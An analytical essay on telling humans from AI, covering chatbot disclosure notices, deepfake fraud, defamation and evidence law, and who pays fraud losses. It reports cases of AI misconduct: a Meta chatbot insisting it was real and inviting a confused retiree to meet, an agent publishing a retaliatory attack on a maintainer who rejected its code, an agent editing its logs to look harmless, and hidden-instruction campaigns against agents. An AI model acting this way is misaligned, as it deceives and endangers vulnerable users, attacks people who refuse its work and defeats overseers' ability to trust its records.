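The conversations are the best evidence that people can still tell AI from humans. None of the nine systems came close to passing as human, mainly because their rhythm was too regular and they lacked breaths, hesitations and convincing emotion. But those systems are now more than a year old. A fraudster can also avoid these flaws by speaking through software that changes his voice but keeps his own rhythm and hesitations.

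Scam calls may be harder to judge than neutral sentences. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of fraudulent calls about banks, taxes and prizes, half spoken by AI voices and half by human actors. The listeners judged only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence. They relied on pauses and on words like "um", which the researchers had written into the scripts for both the AI voices and the actors. The experiment used only two human speakers, and people reading "um" from a script may not sound very natural, so the exact figure means little.

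People are better at spotting fake faces in videos than in still pictures. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reports that viewers did no better than chance on still pictures, but about 1,900 people outperformed detection algorithms on short videos. In the experiment in the table, viewers made more mistakes with fake videos than with real ones, but were equally confident about both.

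Those viewers were watching recordings, but a face can also be faked on a live call. This takes only one public photograph and a consumer graphics card, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), which cites a widely reported case in which a company transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief. One precaution is to ask the caller to move in a way that the software cannot easily copy. The researchers tested such requests in 108 live sessions and found that some helped automated detectors little or not at all, so turning one's head when asked is weak evidence that a caller is genuine.

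### The growing suspicion of real people

Since 2021, listeners have become more likely to mistake real voices for fake ones. In Müller's comparison, accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent, while accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent.

Hearing convincing AI voices can make people doubt real human ones within a single session. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners who heard them mixed with generic AI voices correctly identified 81 per cent of the human recordings, while those who heard them mixed with voice clones identified only 62 per cent.

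This is a serious problem for anyone who screens calls by ear. Suppose a receptionist receives 1,000 calls, 100 of which use cloned voices. At the error rates that Barrington and colleagues found, she would recognise 61 of the clones but also mistake 293 real callers for machines. If she hung up on everyone who sounded artificial, about five out of six of those callers would be human.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not improve their judgements. The researchers hope that more specialised training would. Experience seems to help a little, though experienced listeners still make mistakes. In the test of whole conversations, people who were most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for the least familiar.

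### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

A truthful notice may not be enough if people cannot tell humans from AI agents by themselves. In one well-documented case, a man believed a bot was a woman despite a notice.

Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, was a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. After a stroke in 2017, he never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. In the Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed what happened from interviews with the family and the transcript of his chats.

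Wongbandue had been writing on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The conversation began when he typed the letter T, apparently by mistake. Billie's replies soon became flirtatious. He told it, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it said it had romantic feelings for him, he suggested they wait and meet first, and it offered to visit him that weekend. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it answered. It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

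On 25 March, he packed a suitcase. Linda pointed out that he no longer knew anybody in the city, and she feared that robbers were luring him there. She put their daughter on the phone to dissuade him, and later hid the phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. That evening he set off for the station at a jog, fell near a university car park and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March. The family learned that his friend was an AI only when they looked through his phone.

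The chat had carried two AI labels. A line at the top read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, sat next to the profile picture. Meta's internal rules placed no restriction on its chatbots claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. Meta declined to comment on the death, and four months later Billie was still inviting users on dates.

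More notices of the same kind might have changed nothing. The transcript is about 1,000 words, so the reminder every three hours that several states now require might never have appeared. Wongbandue also asked whether the bot was real, as a sensible user should. His daughter thought he would probably not have believed somebody was waiting for him if the bot had not said it was real. Washington's rule against companions that claim to be human addresses the cause of his mistake much more directly.

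Meta could argue that it had told him the truth in writing. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) argues that disclaimers should not be a complete defence, and imagines a carmaker that warns customers not to rely on its brakes. The comparison fits here, because a label gives little protection if the chatbot contradicts it when asked directly.

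MacCarthy also proposes that a company should be liable whenever a human would be liable for giving the same advice. This rule would be of limited help to Wongbandue's family. Even if a human had cruelly invited him to a false address, a court might decide that his fall on the way to the station was too remote a consequence. The family would have to argue that Meta could foresee its bot sending a confused person out alone at night, and that an accident on the journey was part of that danger.

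### What a notice can change

One case cannot show how notices affect most people, and there is little experimental evidence. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, played 47 listeners real, artificial and partly artificial speech, and varied what the listeners were told about its source. The labels had no significant overall effect on how well people detected the artificial speech. With so few listeners, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

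In an older field experiment, by contrast, a spoken notice that customers could not scroll past clearly affected what they did. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or chatbots. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers did. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 per cent, which gave the company a strong reason to leave the notice out. Customers are more used to bots now, so the fall may be smaller today.

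That result bears on whether a notice would have stopped the woman who sent $6,000 to "Daniel". If people in her position reacted as those customers did, about four out of five would have kept their money, which is more than the civil standard of proof requires. The company would reply that those customers hadn't spent 90 evenings talking with the caller, and that she might have sent the money even if she knew Daniel was software. She could also have forgotten a notice from the first evening by the time of the last. Her case would be stronger if the law required a notice at the moment a bot asks for money.

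A notice can correct a mistake about what someone is talking to, but it probably does less to reduce attachment. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, also knew he was using a chatbot app, but he believed an angel was speaking through it. A notice saying "made by AI" would not have contradicted that belief.

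### What reasonable care requires

The evidence on detection makes it hard to call a person careless merely for believing a good imitation, but acting on that belief can still be careless. A reasonable person who knows how often people misjudge voices would rely less on how a caller sounds and more on checks that do not depend on it. If a caller who sounds like her son asks for $6,000, she can hang up and call his usual number.

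Learned Hand, the American judge who decided the case of the tugs without radios, later expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula. A person who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose calling back takes the mother a dollar's worth of time and trouble, and one such request in 500 is fake. The expected loss is $6,000 ÷ 500, or $12, so she should call back. She need not call back if her son only wants a lift from the station, because she would lose little if the request were fake.

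The same formula explains why the law should expect less of vulnerable people. For a man with dementia, B may be very large, because he has to remember that fakes exist, suspect this one and carry out the check. Many American courts already consider a claimant's mental disability when they decide whether he was careless of his own safety, although they usually hold a mentally disabled defendant to the ordinary standard. American consumer regulators judge a practice aimed at a particular group, such as the elderly, by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. EU consumer law has a similar rule for people whose age or infirmity makes them vulnerable in a way the trader should foresee.

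Where the law holds users to a lower standard, it should hold the company to a higher one. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled tool across the approach as a warning. This was adequate for people who could see, but a blind man missed the tool with his stick, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because blind people commonly walk alone in cities and the board should have guarded against their falling. It is at least as predictable that confused and lonely people will use messaging apps, so a company should not design its only warning for users who read small print.

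A bot that truthfully answers "are you real?" protects confused users without offending anyone else. Simple precautions like this meet two objections that companies might raise, that they cannot assess the mental health of every user and that treating all adults as frail would be insulting. A company that markets to the public can take such a precaution once for millions of users, whereas each user would have to protect himself separately. If a user has told the bot that he is confused after a stroke, as Wongbandue did, the company's own records contain the warning.

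The user's carelessness matters less if the company or fraudster deceived him deliberately. English courts cannot reduce damages for deceit on the ground that the victim was careless. The reasonable-person standard therefore matters mainly in claims against careless operators and intermediaries.

It also applies to people who mistreat humans they take for bots. In the research, listeners mistook real voices for fake ones between about an eighth and two-fifths of the time, which makes such a mistake more believable. But someone who knows these error rates can hardly claim to have been certain, and his doubt may make him reckless, as with the threats to fifty accounts.

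Organisations can buy detectors that individuals lack. A detector in Müller's study was right more than 94.5 per cent of the time, far more often than the listeners. But if it were equally accurate on real and cloned voices, a firm that received 100,000 calls, 100 of them using cloned voices, would catch about 95 of the clones and wrongly flag about 5,500 real callers. A reasonable firm would therefore treat a flag as a reason to call back rather than refuse to deal with the caller.

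### The experiment that courts need

Most of these arguments depend on how people behave when they do not expect a machine, and tests in which they are looking for one cannot show that. A better experiment would recruit adults of all ages to use a social app for several weeks. They would agree in advance that the researchers might mislead them about some of their contacts. Some contacts would be people and others bots, and the researchers would randomly assign each user to one of five conditions:

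- no notice
- a notice at the start
- a permanent label
- a notice whenever a contact asks for money or a meeting
- no notice, but a truthful answer to anyone who asks

The researchers would record what users believed, whether they agreed to pay or meet, and how attached they became. They would also record how often users dismissed human contacts as bots, because a notice that protects people from machines might make them crueller to one another. If 10 per cent of users agreed to pay without a notice and 5 per cent agreed with one, the researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. People with early dementia would need separate safeguards, but excluding them would leave out the users courts know least about.

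If a permanent label prevented most payments, the case for disclosure laws would be much stronger, and a user who ignored the label would have a weaker claim. If only a notice at the moment of payment worked, laws that require a line at the top of the chat would be putting it in the wrong place. If people paid just as often whatever notice they saw, a company could hardly say that its label had fulfilled its duty, and courts would have reason to examine what the company had allowed the bot to ask for.

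## How to prove whether a person or a machine acted

Unlike researchers running an experiment, who know which contacts are bots, a court has to work out afterwards whether a person or a machine acted, using whatever traces remain. Often only the defendant knows what happened. An incident in February 2026 left an unusually full public record, and the person behind it came forward, but outsiders still cannot be sure whether a human ordered the attack.

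### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Programmers download it about 130 million times a month, according to HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026). An AI agent running on OpenClaw, with an account called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said it would make one operation 36 per cent faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to take responsibility for each contribution, and because he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

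The agent then searched his past contributions and, on 11 February, published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. It also posted a link under the closed proposal with the words "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026) recorded the next day. The agent's log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), has a section headed "Counterattack" and a set of commands labelled "Research the target". The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

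In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, MJ Rathbun, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility, whereas nobody knew who was running MJ Rathbun.

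The operator eventually came forward anonymously and said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything it did. The operator told it to blog often and otherwise sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". When it reported a comment on its work, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

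The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

They also published the agent's configuration file, SOUL.md, which describes its personality in plain English. The file included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to be "an asshole". OpenClaw's default version of this file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had been added. The operator suspected that connecting the agent to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had led to some of the changes.

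### What the traces can show

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He based these figures on personal judgement, not calculation.

The best evidence against a human impostor is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for someone working by hand, and the posts had many features typical of AI writing. The operator's own post had spelling mistakes, and its apostrophes were curly where the agent's were straight, which suggests somebody wrote it in a word processor.

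This evidence does much less to show whether the operator ordered the attack. A person can type one sentence in the eighth hour, and the agent will still do the research, write in its usual style and carry on all night. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted that prompting one to do it was also "trivial". Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a 59-hour run is equally likely with and without an order, Shambaugh's odds stay at 75 to 20.

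Some of the other evidence depends on the operator's honesty. The configuration file in the operator's statement matches the one on the agent's blog, but the operator could upload to that blog. The agent commented that it was only after the incident that its operator told it not to waste effort arguing, but the same comment confused the agent with its operator. The apology and the lack of further attacks suggest that the operator did not want to cause trouble, while the anonymity and the six-day delay suggest the opposite.

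Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh asked whoever claimed the agent to send him a unique code and post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible way to reject impostors, but it proves only who controls the account now. To find out who caused the attack, a court would need the messages between the operator and the agent. These may survive on the operator's machine, and the model companies may have fragments of them.

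### What the operator might have to answer for

No court has ruled on this case. The analysis here applies general principles of American law, with some comparisons to English law, to facts that come partly from an anonymous operator.

Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists the elements of defamation as a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to somebody else, fault and damages. Shambaugh would have to prove all of them. Much of the post might not qualify as a statement of fact, because calling somebody insecure is usually an opinion. He would have to identify particular false facts, and he says the agent invented some.

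Shambaugh would also need evidence of harm. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT made a false statement to a single reader, who immediately saw that it was wrong. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim might also fail in England, where claimants must show serious harm to reputation. Shambaugh has stronger evidence of harm, since many people read the attack and some believed it. Wolf River, a business suing over false AI statements, has stronger evidence than he does because it can point to cancelled contracts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

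The level of fault Shambaugh has to prove depends on whether he is a public figure. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The operator might argue that maintaining such popular software makes Shambaugh a public figure in disputes about it, but a defendant cannot turn a private person into a public figure merely by attacking him.

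| What happened | Defamation | Harassment | Facts that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, and the operator had made its file combative | Negligence is arguable; recklessness is hard to prove if the operator had not read the post | Weak, since no human meant to harass him | Who wrote the file, and whether the agent had been hostile before |
| The agent acted alone after making its own file combative | Negligence depends on whether the operator should have checked for changes | Weak for the same reason | Past versions of the file, and any messages telling the operator about changes |
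| The operator ordered or approved the attack | Strong if the operator knew it was false or had serious doubts; otherwise negligence | Possible, if the operator meant to harass him and did so repeatedly | The instructions, and any draft the operator saw |
| A human posed as the agent | As for any human author | As for any human author | Login records, drafts and the writer's sources |

Harassment is harder to prove, even if a human was behind the post. American states often require intent to harass, and many also require repeated conduct. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions, but it is enough that the defendant ought to have known the conduct amounted to harassment. The attack, the link and the agent's log all appeared within hours, so a court might treat them as a single incident.

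The operator may also be liable for leaving the post online. In 1952, a California court held that a tavern could be liable for graffiti on its lavatory wall that defamed a woman if the owner knew about it and did not remove it within a reasonable time. Courts have been cautious about applying this rule to websites. If the rule applied here, Shambaugh would not need to prove who wrote the post, only that the operator knew what it said, could have removed it and unreasonably failed to do so.

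Shambaugh may not need to prove authorship for negligence either. Suppose a court thinks it careless to give an unsupervised agent a combative personality and a public blog. The operator is then at fault on every explanation except, perhaps, that the agent rewrote its own personality file. If that explanation accounts for half of the 75 per cent chance Shambaugh gives to the agent having acted on its own, the probability that the operator is at fault is still 62.5 per cent, which is enough in a civil case. A prosecutor who had to prove that a human intended the attack would have a probability of only 25 per cent.

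HIIG similarly distinguishes responsibility for a statement from responsibility for the system that produced it, and suggests that the second may suit cases where no human chose the words. Responsibility for the system is also easier to prove, because a rule based on whether the operator supervised the agent properly can work even if nobody finds out who thought of the attack.

OpenClaw's developers would probably point to their licence, which disclaims liability, as *No One to Blame* (2026) notes. But Shambaugh never accepted that licence, so it cannot waive his claim. He would still have to show that the developers owed him a duty of care and breached it.

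### What posting times revealed on Moltbook

To support the possibility that a human was posing as an AI, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that he says estimated that 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots. The finding of the study, Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), is narrower. Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March, according to *Governance by Design* (2026). Its agents wrote about founding a religion and about humanity being obsolete, which many observers took as a sign of machine consciousness. Li tried to find out how far humans were responsible.

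OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, and Moltbook instructed them to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would make the intervals less regular. He calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which also average four hours, give one well above 1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

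Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous on this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The 54.8 per cent is a share of agents, not of activity, and includes genuine agents whose owners sometimes told them to post. Li could not classify 82 per cent of all agents in the data because they had posted too rarely. He also could not measure how often the method was wrong, because he did not know the true status of any set of agents. An agent that posts whenever somebody rejects its code would look irregular even if no human was involved.

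Li's main check relied on an outage. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this to mean that agents with attentive humans had returned first. But elsewhere in the paper he attributes a rise in regular posting over the next few days to scheduled agents returning before the humans did. He also puts the outage at 44 hours, although the times he gives are almost 68 hours apart. Li acknowledges that he worked under extreme time pressure and that errors may remain.

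*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied the same threshold to a different sample of Moltbook agents and classified only 20.1 per cent as human-influenced. Another method flagged 8.8 per cent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers two months of posts, concludes that researchers cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a human or operated by one. Because the estimates differ so much, a court should treat irregular timing only as a reason to look for better evidence.

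Moltbook's own checks also failed both to keep humans out and to recognize an AI agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that humans had got past the checks to run spam campaigns. An agent called eudaemon_0 sometimes posted long comments milliseconds apart, which no human could do. Moltbook still briefly suspended it for failing a test meant to show that it was an AI, according to *Autoreflection* (2026).

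### "My agent did it"

Defendants blamed software long before AI agents existed. In September 2001, someone attacked the Port of Houston's web systems from a computer belonging to Aaron Caffrey, a British teenager. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* describes his prosecution as the first jury trial in the UK under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Caffrey agreed that the attack came from his computer but said that hackers had taken control of it with a Trojan, a malicious program that looks harmless, and had planted the evidence against him.

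Nobody found a Trojan on Caffrey's computer. SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* reports that Caffrey said it had deleted itself, and the prosecution replied that no such technology existed. In October 2003, the jury took three hours to acquit him unanimously. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reported that experts feared the verdict would profoundly affect later prosecutions. In Help Net Security's *Teen Hacker Cleared By Jury*, a security consultant worried that suspects could now deny responsibility for whatever their computers did, even without any sign of a break-in.

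The defence also protected people who had evidence to support it. SCL describes two other cases from 2002 and 2003 in which men faced charges over indecent images of children. Experts found 11 Trojans on Julian Green's computer, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Prosecutors also accepted expert evidence that a Trojan had put the images on Karl Schofield's machine. Courts might have convicted both men if a rule had required them to ignore claims about malware.

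Unlike Caffrey, a defendant who blames his own agent admits that he installed the software, gave it access to his accounts and left it running. Those admissions prove much of a civil claim for careless supervision. California law also prevents him from using the agent's autonomy as a defence to such a claim, but that law covers only civil defendants (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). If the agent really produced the threat unprompted, he is not guilty of a crime that requires him to have intended it.

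A defendant who blames an AI agent has a technically more plausible story than Caffrey's. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a missing record no longer proves that a defendant is lying. A prosecutor should ask whether the agent was running at the time, whether it had access to the account and whether it had done anything similar before.

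An expert could also rerun the agent, giving 200 fresh copies the same configuration file and the same provocation. If 30 of them write an attack, the defendant's claim that the agent acted on its own is plausible. If none do, the true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, which weakens his claim. But the court only sees the agents that misbehaved. If two million people run agents and each agent meets one such provocation a month, a reaction with a chance of 1 in 100,000 will still happen about 20 times a month. The defendant's case may be one of those 20, so a low rate alone is not enough to convict him. The expert also needs the right file, the same model and the agent's stored memories. MJ Rathbun's operator had used several models, so the right one could be hard to identify.

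American courts have no special rule for this kind of evidence. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards for expert testimony. This could cover the output of a program that classifies an account as a bot. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that dozens of comments criticized the draft, some as premature and others as too broad. The committee decided in May 2026 not to proceed for now and scheduled a conference with experts for October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

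### When genuine evidence is called a fake

A defendant can also claim that a genuine recording of him is AI-made. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, saying he was often the target of deepfakes. In 2023, the judge objected that this would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had said. Litigants can also present deepfakes as genuine evidence. In September 2025, a California judge dismissed a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video as a witness's testimony.

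Under the existing federal rules, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find an item genuine. For a recording, testimony from a witness who knows the speaker's voice is usually enough. That standard is low, given that listeners in one experiment mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. Under the draft, described in the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it was a deepfake. The other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. A man could not get a threatening voicemail excluded merely by saying that anyone can clone a voice. He would need evidence, such as telephone records showing that he was on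 another call at the time.

UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes how the committee decided in 2025 to keep the rule in reserve so it could act quickly if problems arose. The committee wrote in its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee* that it planned to study deepfakes further at its next meeting. The draft rule seems fair when both sides are companies with experts, but it may be hard on a poor defendant who knows a recording is fake and can't afford the analysis to prove it. Courts could reduce this problem by paying for a neutral expert when the recording is central to a criminal charge.

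### Logs, unmasking orders and presumptions

Legislatures could require operators to keep logs. In a case like Shambaugh's, a useful log would contain every human instruction, configuration file change and public action, with the time of each. If it showed that the agent read the rejection at 2:13, searched for Shambaugh at 2:14 and published at 2:40, with no human message in between, the operator's account would be much more credible.

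Operators can alter their own logs, so an outside party should be able to detect changes. The operator's software could send a short digital fingerprint of the log to an independent service every hour. If anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, which would protect the privacy of people who use agents for their letters and medical appointments. This method would not detect an instruction that the operator never logged, although the model company's records might.

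The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but a hobbyist's coding agent is unlikely to count as one. In American federal courts, a party must preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the court may presume that they were unfavourable. That rule doesn't cover records the operator never made. A sensible duty to keep logs would apply to agents that can publish, message strangers or spend money, and would require operators to keep the logs for a year or so. In a civil case, the court could then resolve doubts against an operator who had kept no log.

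Logs are of little use to a victim who does not know whose they are. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub or a model company to identify the account holder. English courts can make similar orders against a business that was involved, even innocently, in someone else's wrongdoing. American courts often require evidence for each part of the claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, but Shambaugh would struggle to prove what the operator knew before learning who the operator was. In cases involving agents, other courts should follow *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which Delaware's Supreme Court did not require evidence of the speaker's state of mind at that stage.

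Such an order may lead only to a disposable email address, but it is better than leaving the search to the public. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt. A crowd could easily have picked the wrong person.

A presumption against the account holder would help where logs are missing. The court would assume that the account holder, or an agent they were responsible for, made the post unless the account holder produced evidence otherwise. Many American cities similarly send speed-camera fines to the car's registered owner, who can show that somebody else was driving. The presumption suits civil claims because the account holder usually has better access to the evidence than the victim. It should cover only who controlled the account, so the victim would still have to prove fault.

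### The account holder who did nothing

Hijacked accounts make it harder to prove who acted. Moltbook's breach exposed about 1.5 million agent keys, and anyone with a key could post as that agent, so an agent's name on a post during that period was very weak evidence of who was behind it. A stranger can also influence an agent without a key, by hiding instructions in text the agent will read. *When Agents Talk* found such campaigns on Moltbook. MJ Rathbun's operator says the agent spent time on Moltbook. There is no evidence that hidden instructions influenced it, but this is a fourth possible explanation that Shambaugh's odds leave out.

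Suppose 1,000 people each face a claim over an abusive post from their account, and hijackers wrote 50 of the posts. If 30 of the 50 account holders who were hijacked can show a login from an unfamiliar device or a prompt complaint to the platform, the presumption that account holders wrote their own posts will make the other 20 pay for something they did not do. A legislature might accept that error rate for modest damages, particularly if a security alert from the platform were enough to rebut the presumption, but it should not accept that rate for prison sentences. In the United States, the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so a criminal court could not simply presume that the account holder wrote a threat.

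Courts that trust computer records too readily can convict innocent people, as happened in Britain. The Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants could not obtain the records that might have helped them. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

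A person accused of something a hijacked agent did could be in the same position, because the platform and the model company hold most of the records. Before a criminal trial, both should have to give the defence the login history, the agent's instructions and any reports of a breach. If those records no longer exist and the only evidence is the name on the account, the court should acquit.

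## Who bears a fraud loss when the deceiver cannot be reached

Proving who committed a fraud does little to help the victim if that person is abroad, anonymous or penniless. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's finance chief in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. He then joined a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all deepfakes. According to Fortune (2024), he put aside his initial suspicions and paid out HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. The South China Morning Post reported that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week.

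Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police learned of the fraud on 29 January, after the money had gone, and had still arrested nobody a few days later. Unless police have since recovered the money or an insurer paid, Arup bore the loss itself.

Consumers lose smaller sums far more often. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites industry figures of £1.3 billion for British fraud losses in 2025. Victims themselves sent about £461 million of this through Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers. That total includes fake shops and investments as well as impersonation. In Ireland, customers bore about three-quarters of fraud losses in 2025, or €84 million of €112.7 million, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

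### Who made the payment

If a thief gets into a customer's account and sends money from it, payment law treats the payment as unauthorised, and the bank normally has to refund it. But if the thief persuades the customer to send the money herself, the payment is authorised, even though she would never have made it if she had known the truth. She then normally bears the loss unless a special rule protects her.

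A recent European case shows how strong the protection against unauthorised payments can be. A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to take about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. *Payment services* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that the court ruled against the bank on 15 October. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money later, but it must then prove that the customer was grossly negligent.

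If the thief had talked her into making the transfer herself, she could not have relied on this rule. Banks defend the distinction by saying that they must follow their customers' instructions and cannot know why a customer wants to pay somebody. But a customer who gives her password to a stranger may then be better protected than one who keeps it secret and is tricked into making the payment herself. A convincing cloned voice makes it easier to trick customers into paying, which spares the thief from having to get past the bank's security himself.

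### A call in a daughter's voice

Suppose a mother answers the phone and hears a clone of her daughter's voice, crying. The caller says she has caused a car accident and needs 20,000 for a lawyer within the hour. The mother sends the money by ordinary bank transfer to an account in her own country. By the time she reaches her real daughter, the receiving account is empty.

In Britain, a consumer tricked into sending a fraudster £20,000 should get nearly all of it back. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a payment, whoever the fraudster pretended to be. The refund is limited to £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100, so she would receive at least £19,900. Her bank normally has five business days to pay and can recover half from the bank that received the money.

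Her bank can refuse a refund if it shows that she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about this payment. It cannot use that exception, or deduct the £100, if she is vulnerable in a way that materially affected her ability to protect herself. The scheme also excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so she would have had no right to a refund under it if she had been asked to send the money through an exchange.

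In the European Union, she would usually get nothing, and a new Payment Services Regulation will probably not change that. National governments approved the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament backed it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, in roughly autumn 2028 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

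Article 59 of the regulation gives customers a right to a refund only if the fraudster pretended to be their own bank and used a channel attributed to it, such as its telephone number. Parliament's earlier version, in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), also covered "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature". That would have helped someone deceived by a false police officer, but a court would probably not have counted an impersonated daughter as an "entity".

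If the caller had posed as the bank, the mother would get back the full €20,000, as long as she told the bank promptly and reported the fraud to the police. The bank would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It could refuse only if it had objective reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence, and it would first have to ask for her account.

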